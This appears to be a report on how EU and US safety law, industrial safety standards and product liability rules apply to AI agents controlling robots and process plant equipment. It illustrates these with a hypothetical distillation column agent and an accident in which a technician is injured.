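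Suppose a plant adds an agent that runs a robot faster, so that the robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop instead of 0.3. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed engineers usually assume, would get 32 centimetres closer before the robot stopped. If the plant had to fit a new scanner and reprogram the safety controls, the change would count as substantial. The plant would then have to assess the risks, prepare the technical documents, keep them for ten years and declare on its own responsibility that the robot complies. If the agent kept to speeds and tasks the manufacturer had planned for, the plant would avoid these duties.

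The column is mainly a pressure vessel, so other laws matter more. If the site holds enough flammable material, the Seveso III Directive requires the site's operator to manage changes systematically and to revise its safety documents when a change could significantly affect the risk of a major accident. Giving an agent control of the steam flow could be such a change.

### When the AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

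An industrial AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is if it has one of the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as well as some systems for managing workers. An agent that assigns shifts based on employees' behaviour could therefore be high-risk even if it doesn't control any equipment.

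The European Union's 2026 amending regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The regulation's introductory notes exclude systems that serve only purposes such as performance optimisation or automation.

This seems to put the column agent outside the high-risk category, because its purpose is to save steam. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. If a wrong steam flow could raise the pressure dangerously, a regulator might argue that the agent is a safety component. The owners could answer this much better if engineers had shown that no command within the envelope could cause such harm. Even as a safety component, the agent would be high-risk by this route only if product law also required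 an outside assessment.

An AI system that cut off the steam at high pressure would be a clearer case. The Act's high-risk requirements still apply directly to pressure equipment, and safety devices for pressure vessels often need outside assessment.

Under the amendments, the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers must still follow the Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving behaviour from January 2027.

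The amendments also delayed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Replacing an agent's language model would probably count as a significant change.

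Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's full text. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice abnormal behaviour, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The organisation using the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The oversight provisions don't require a person to approve each action, so a system in autonomous mode can comply. An off switch alone isn't enough, because the overseers also have to know when to use it.

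### Process safety in the United States

OSHA's rule applies to processes that involve more than a set quantity of certain toxic or reactive chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of many flammable gases and liquids. The rule aims to prevent catastrophic releases or minimise their consequences, according to eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online edition of the rule. It doesn't mention AI, but it covers any change to the technology that runs such a process.

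The employer must first compile the written information OSHA specifies on the chemicals, technology and equipment. A team then carries out a process hazard analysis, using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) or another accepted method. The team must consider earlier incidents, human factors, the safeguards and what happens if those safeguards fail. The employer must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years and keep it for the life of the process.

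Management of change is the duty to review a change before making it. It applies to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, but not to a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. The employer has to record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. Affected workers need training before the changed process starts up.

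The rule gives no examples involving AI, but its wording suggests these answers for the hypothetical column:

| Change | Does it need a review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads live data in shadow mode | Perhaps | The new connection could affect the control system |
| Agent begins to set the steam flow | Yes | The control technology and the operators' procedures change |
| Plant updates the model, prompt or tools | Yes, to be safe | The new version may behave differently |
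| Plant widens the operating envelope | Yes | The agent can give commands that nobody has analysed |
| Agent raises the steam from 10 to 10.3 tonnes | No | The plant has already approved this range |
| Plant replaces a server with an identical one | No | This is a replacement in kind |

Two versions of a language model can pass the same tests and still respond differently to an alarm that the tests didn't include. A vendor would therefore have a weak case for calling an updated model a replacement in kind on the grounds that it does the same job and passes the same tests. That argument is reasonable for a pump, because a pump's specification covers nearly everything that matters about it.

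If engineers retrained the column's controller ten times a year, they would need ten reviews. To reduce the work, they could write one procedure that sets out the tests and approvals for routine retraining, then complete a short record each time. An agent that could rewrite its own prompt or tools would need a review whenever it did so, which is a good reason not to give it that ability.

An employer that installs an agent has to assess how the change affects safety, but doesn't always need a new hazard analysis. If the existing analysis assumes that an operator sets the steam, it needs revising. If the change is large enough to alter the written safety information, the plant must also carry out a safety review before start-up.

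The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar rule to protect the public around such sites. J. J. Keller's *Management of change* reproduces the rule's requirement to update safety information and operating procedures when a change affects them. A factory without large quantities of hazardous chemicals may fall outside both rules, but OSHA's requirements on machine guarding and isolating equipment during maintenance still apply when an agent gives the commands.

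### Standards written for predictable software

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts its approach to process plants. Under both, engineers specify exactly what a safety function must do, build it to that specification, test it against each requirement, and analyse the effect of every later change.

Neither standard forbids a plant from using an agent for ordinary control. IEC 61511 allows control systems that don't meet its requirements for safety systems, as long as the plant doesn't assume they are more reliable than the standard permits. The column agent can therefore set the steam flow while a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) guards against high pressure.

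Using AI in the safety function itself is much harder. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. Designers can still use it, but they have to justify doing so. Language models fit the standard's methods badly. Engineers can test whether a safety function cuts off the steam at a set pressure, but they can't completely test a requirement such as "respond sensibly to unusual alarms". They also can't trace a requirement to particular weights among a model's billions, or predict which answers an update will change besides the intended ones.

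ISO 10218:2025 has one part for the robot and another for the cell in which it works. It allows a robot to share space with people if safety functions limit its speed, its force or its distance from them. An agent can choose tasks and movements within those limits as long as it can't change them. The integrator, the company that builds the cell, has to assess the risks of the tasks it expects. If the agent can choose new tools or workpieces, that assessment no longer covers everything the robot might do. For example, a contact force that is safe when the robot holds a rounded plastic box may not be safe when it holds sheet metal with a sharp edge. The plant should therefore restrict the agent to combinations of tools, workpieces and tasks that somebody has assessed.

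ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses AI directly, but as a technical report it contains no requirements for companies to meet. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can use existing safety standards for Class I. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods to make the technology acceptable. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A small frozen model with a few numerical inputs might be Class II, whereas a general language model performing a safety function would be hard to place anywhere but Class III.

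The report separately classifies how a system uses the AI. The column agent isn't part of the safety function, but it can affect it indirectly by making high pressure more frequent. The report puts such uses at level C. At level D, separation and limits on the AI's behaviour prevent any effect on the safety function. The column agent would qualify for level D only if engineers could show that even its worst permitted command would do no harm. ISO and the IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

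In the EU, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, although following the standard isn't compulsory. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has listed in the EU's *Official Journal*. An ISO or IEC standard that isn't listed there doesn't carry this presumption. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machine makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

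### Liability for software and updates

The new Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation for injuries from a defective product, even if nobody was negligent. It treats software as a product, whether it runs inside a machine or separately. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts have to consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into an agent it sells can still be liable for the agent.

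A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and this was within its control. For example, if a vendor learns that the column agent mishandles stuck analysers and could send a correction but doesn't, it can be liable for a resulting injury years after the sale.

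This is a problem for a plant that tests every update before installing it. If the vendor supplies a safety correction and the plant spends three months testing it, the vendor can argue that it had no control over the installation. The plant should switch the agent to its fallback during testing if the known fault could hurt somebody.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose it. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

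EU countries have to adopt national laws implementing the Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, and some are late. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Croatia has done so, but Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts in November. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Earlier in the year, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with member state transposition* listed Spain and Portugal among the countries with no known public progress. In a country without a new law, an injured worker generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts would instead apply the existing law and interpret it in line with the Directive where they can.

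### A spoiled batch and a burned technician

Suppose the hypothetical column is in an EU country that has adopted the Directive, and an integrator supplied the agent in 2027. The agent combines a developer's language model with the integrator's prompt, tools and gateway. It reads in the maintenance database that technicians have cleaned the condenser, but they actually postponed the job. It raises the steam flow from 10 to 10.3 tonnes an hour, well within its envelope. The pressure rises but stays below the level at which the SIS acts. A worn gasket fails, and escaping vapour burns a technician. The operator shuts the column down, which spoils €40,000 of product.

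All four companies could point out that the agent stayed within its limits. This is evidence that the gateway worked, but it doesn't show that the limits were safe or the agent's information was good enough.

The plant owner is responsible for workplace safety. An inspector would ask why the maintenance record was wrong, why nobody had replaced the gasket and whether the hazard analysis considered a dirty condenser. In many countries, accident insurance pays the injured technician and largely prevents a claim against the employer for ordinary negligence. The technician, or an insurer that takes over the claim, therefore has a reason to pursue the companies that made the agent. The law could treat the owner as one of those companies if the owner developed or substantially modified the agent.

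The integrator is probably in the weakest position. It sold the finished agent and let the agent rely on a maintenance record without checking it against live cooling and pressure readings. The integrator can blame the owner for the false record and the gasket, but under the Directive, another party's contribution doesn't reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the injured person. The integrator would have to pay first and then try to recover part of the money from the owner under national law.

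The control-system vendor would argue that its distributed control system (DCS) carried out a valid command correctly. This defence is strong if the vendor supplied only the DCS, but much weaker if it sold the agent as part of the control system or installed an update that removed a check on cooling.

The model developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component. The developer would reply that the model's output was reasonable given a false record, and that the integrator's design caused the danger. That defence would probably succeed unless the developer had advertised the model for this use or concealed a relevant fault. A contract term forbidding industrial use wouldn't by itself block the technician's claim, because companies can't exclude this liability by contract, but it would be evidence of the use the developer intended.

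If several of these companies are liable, the technician can claim the full amount from any one of them. The Directive doesn't cover the spoiled product, because it excludes property used only for business. Who bears that loss depends on the contracts and national law. If the integrator's contract caps its liability at €25,000, for example, the owner might recover that much and lose the other €15,000.

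Each company would need different records to support its account:

| Company | Records it would need |
|---|---|
| Plant owner | Hazard analysis, change approvals, maintenance and training records, gateway log, alarms and operators' actions |
| Integrator | Specification, risk assessment, test results, reasons for the limits, warnings given to the owner, every version of the prompt and tools |
| Control-system vendor | Commands received and carried out, software versions, updates offered and installed, known faults |
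| Model developer | Model version, instructions and stated limits, test results, fault reports, notices of changes |

The integrator may need the gateway log to defend itself, but the plant owner holds it, so their contract should give the integrator access after an accident. The log should contain the exact prompt, the readings, the model's reply and the gateway's decision, because nobody will be able to run the model again if the developer has withdrawn that version.

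The minimum legal periods for keeping records can end before an injured person's time to sue runs out. The Machinery Regulation requires data on the decisions of some software-based safety systems to be kept for one year, and records of safety software versions for five. But an injured person usually has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The final limit is normally ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. At 100 kilobytes a decision, the column agent would produce about 1.75 gigabytes of records a year, or 44 gigabytes in 25 years, so the plant can easily keep them all.
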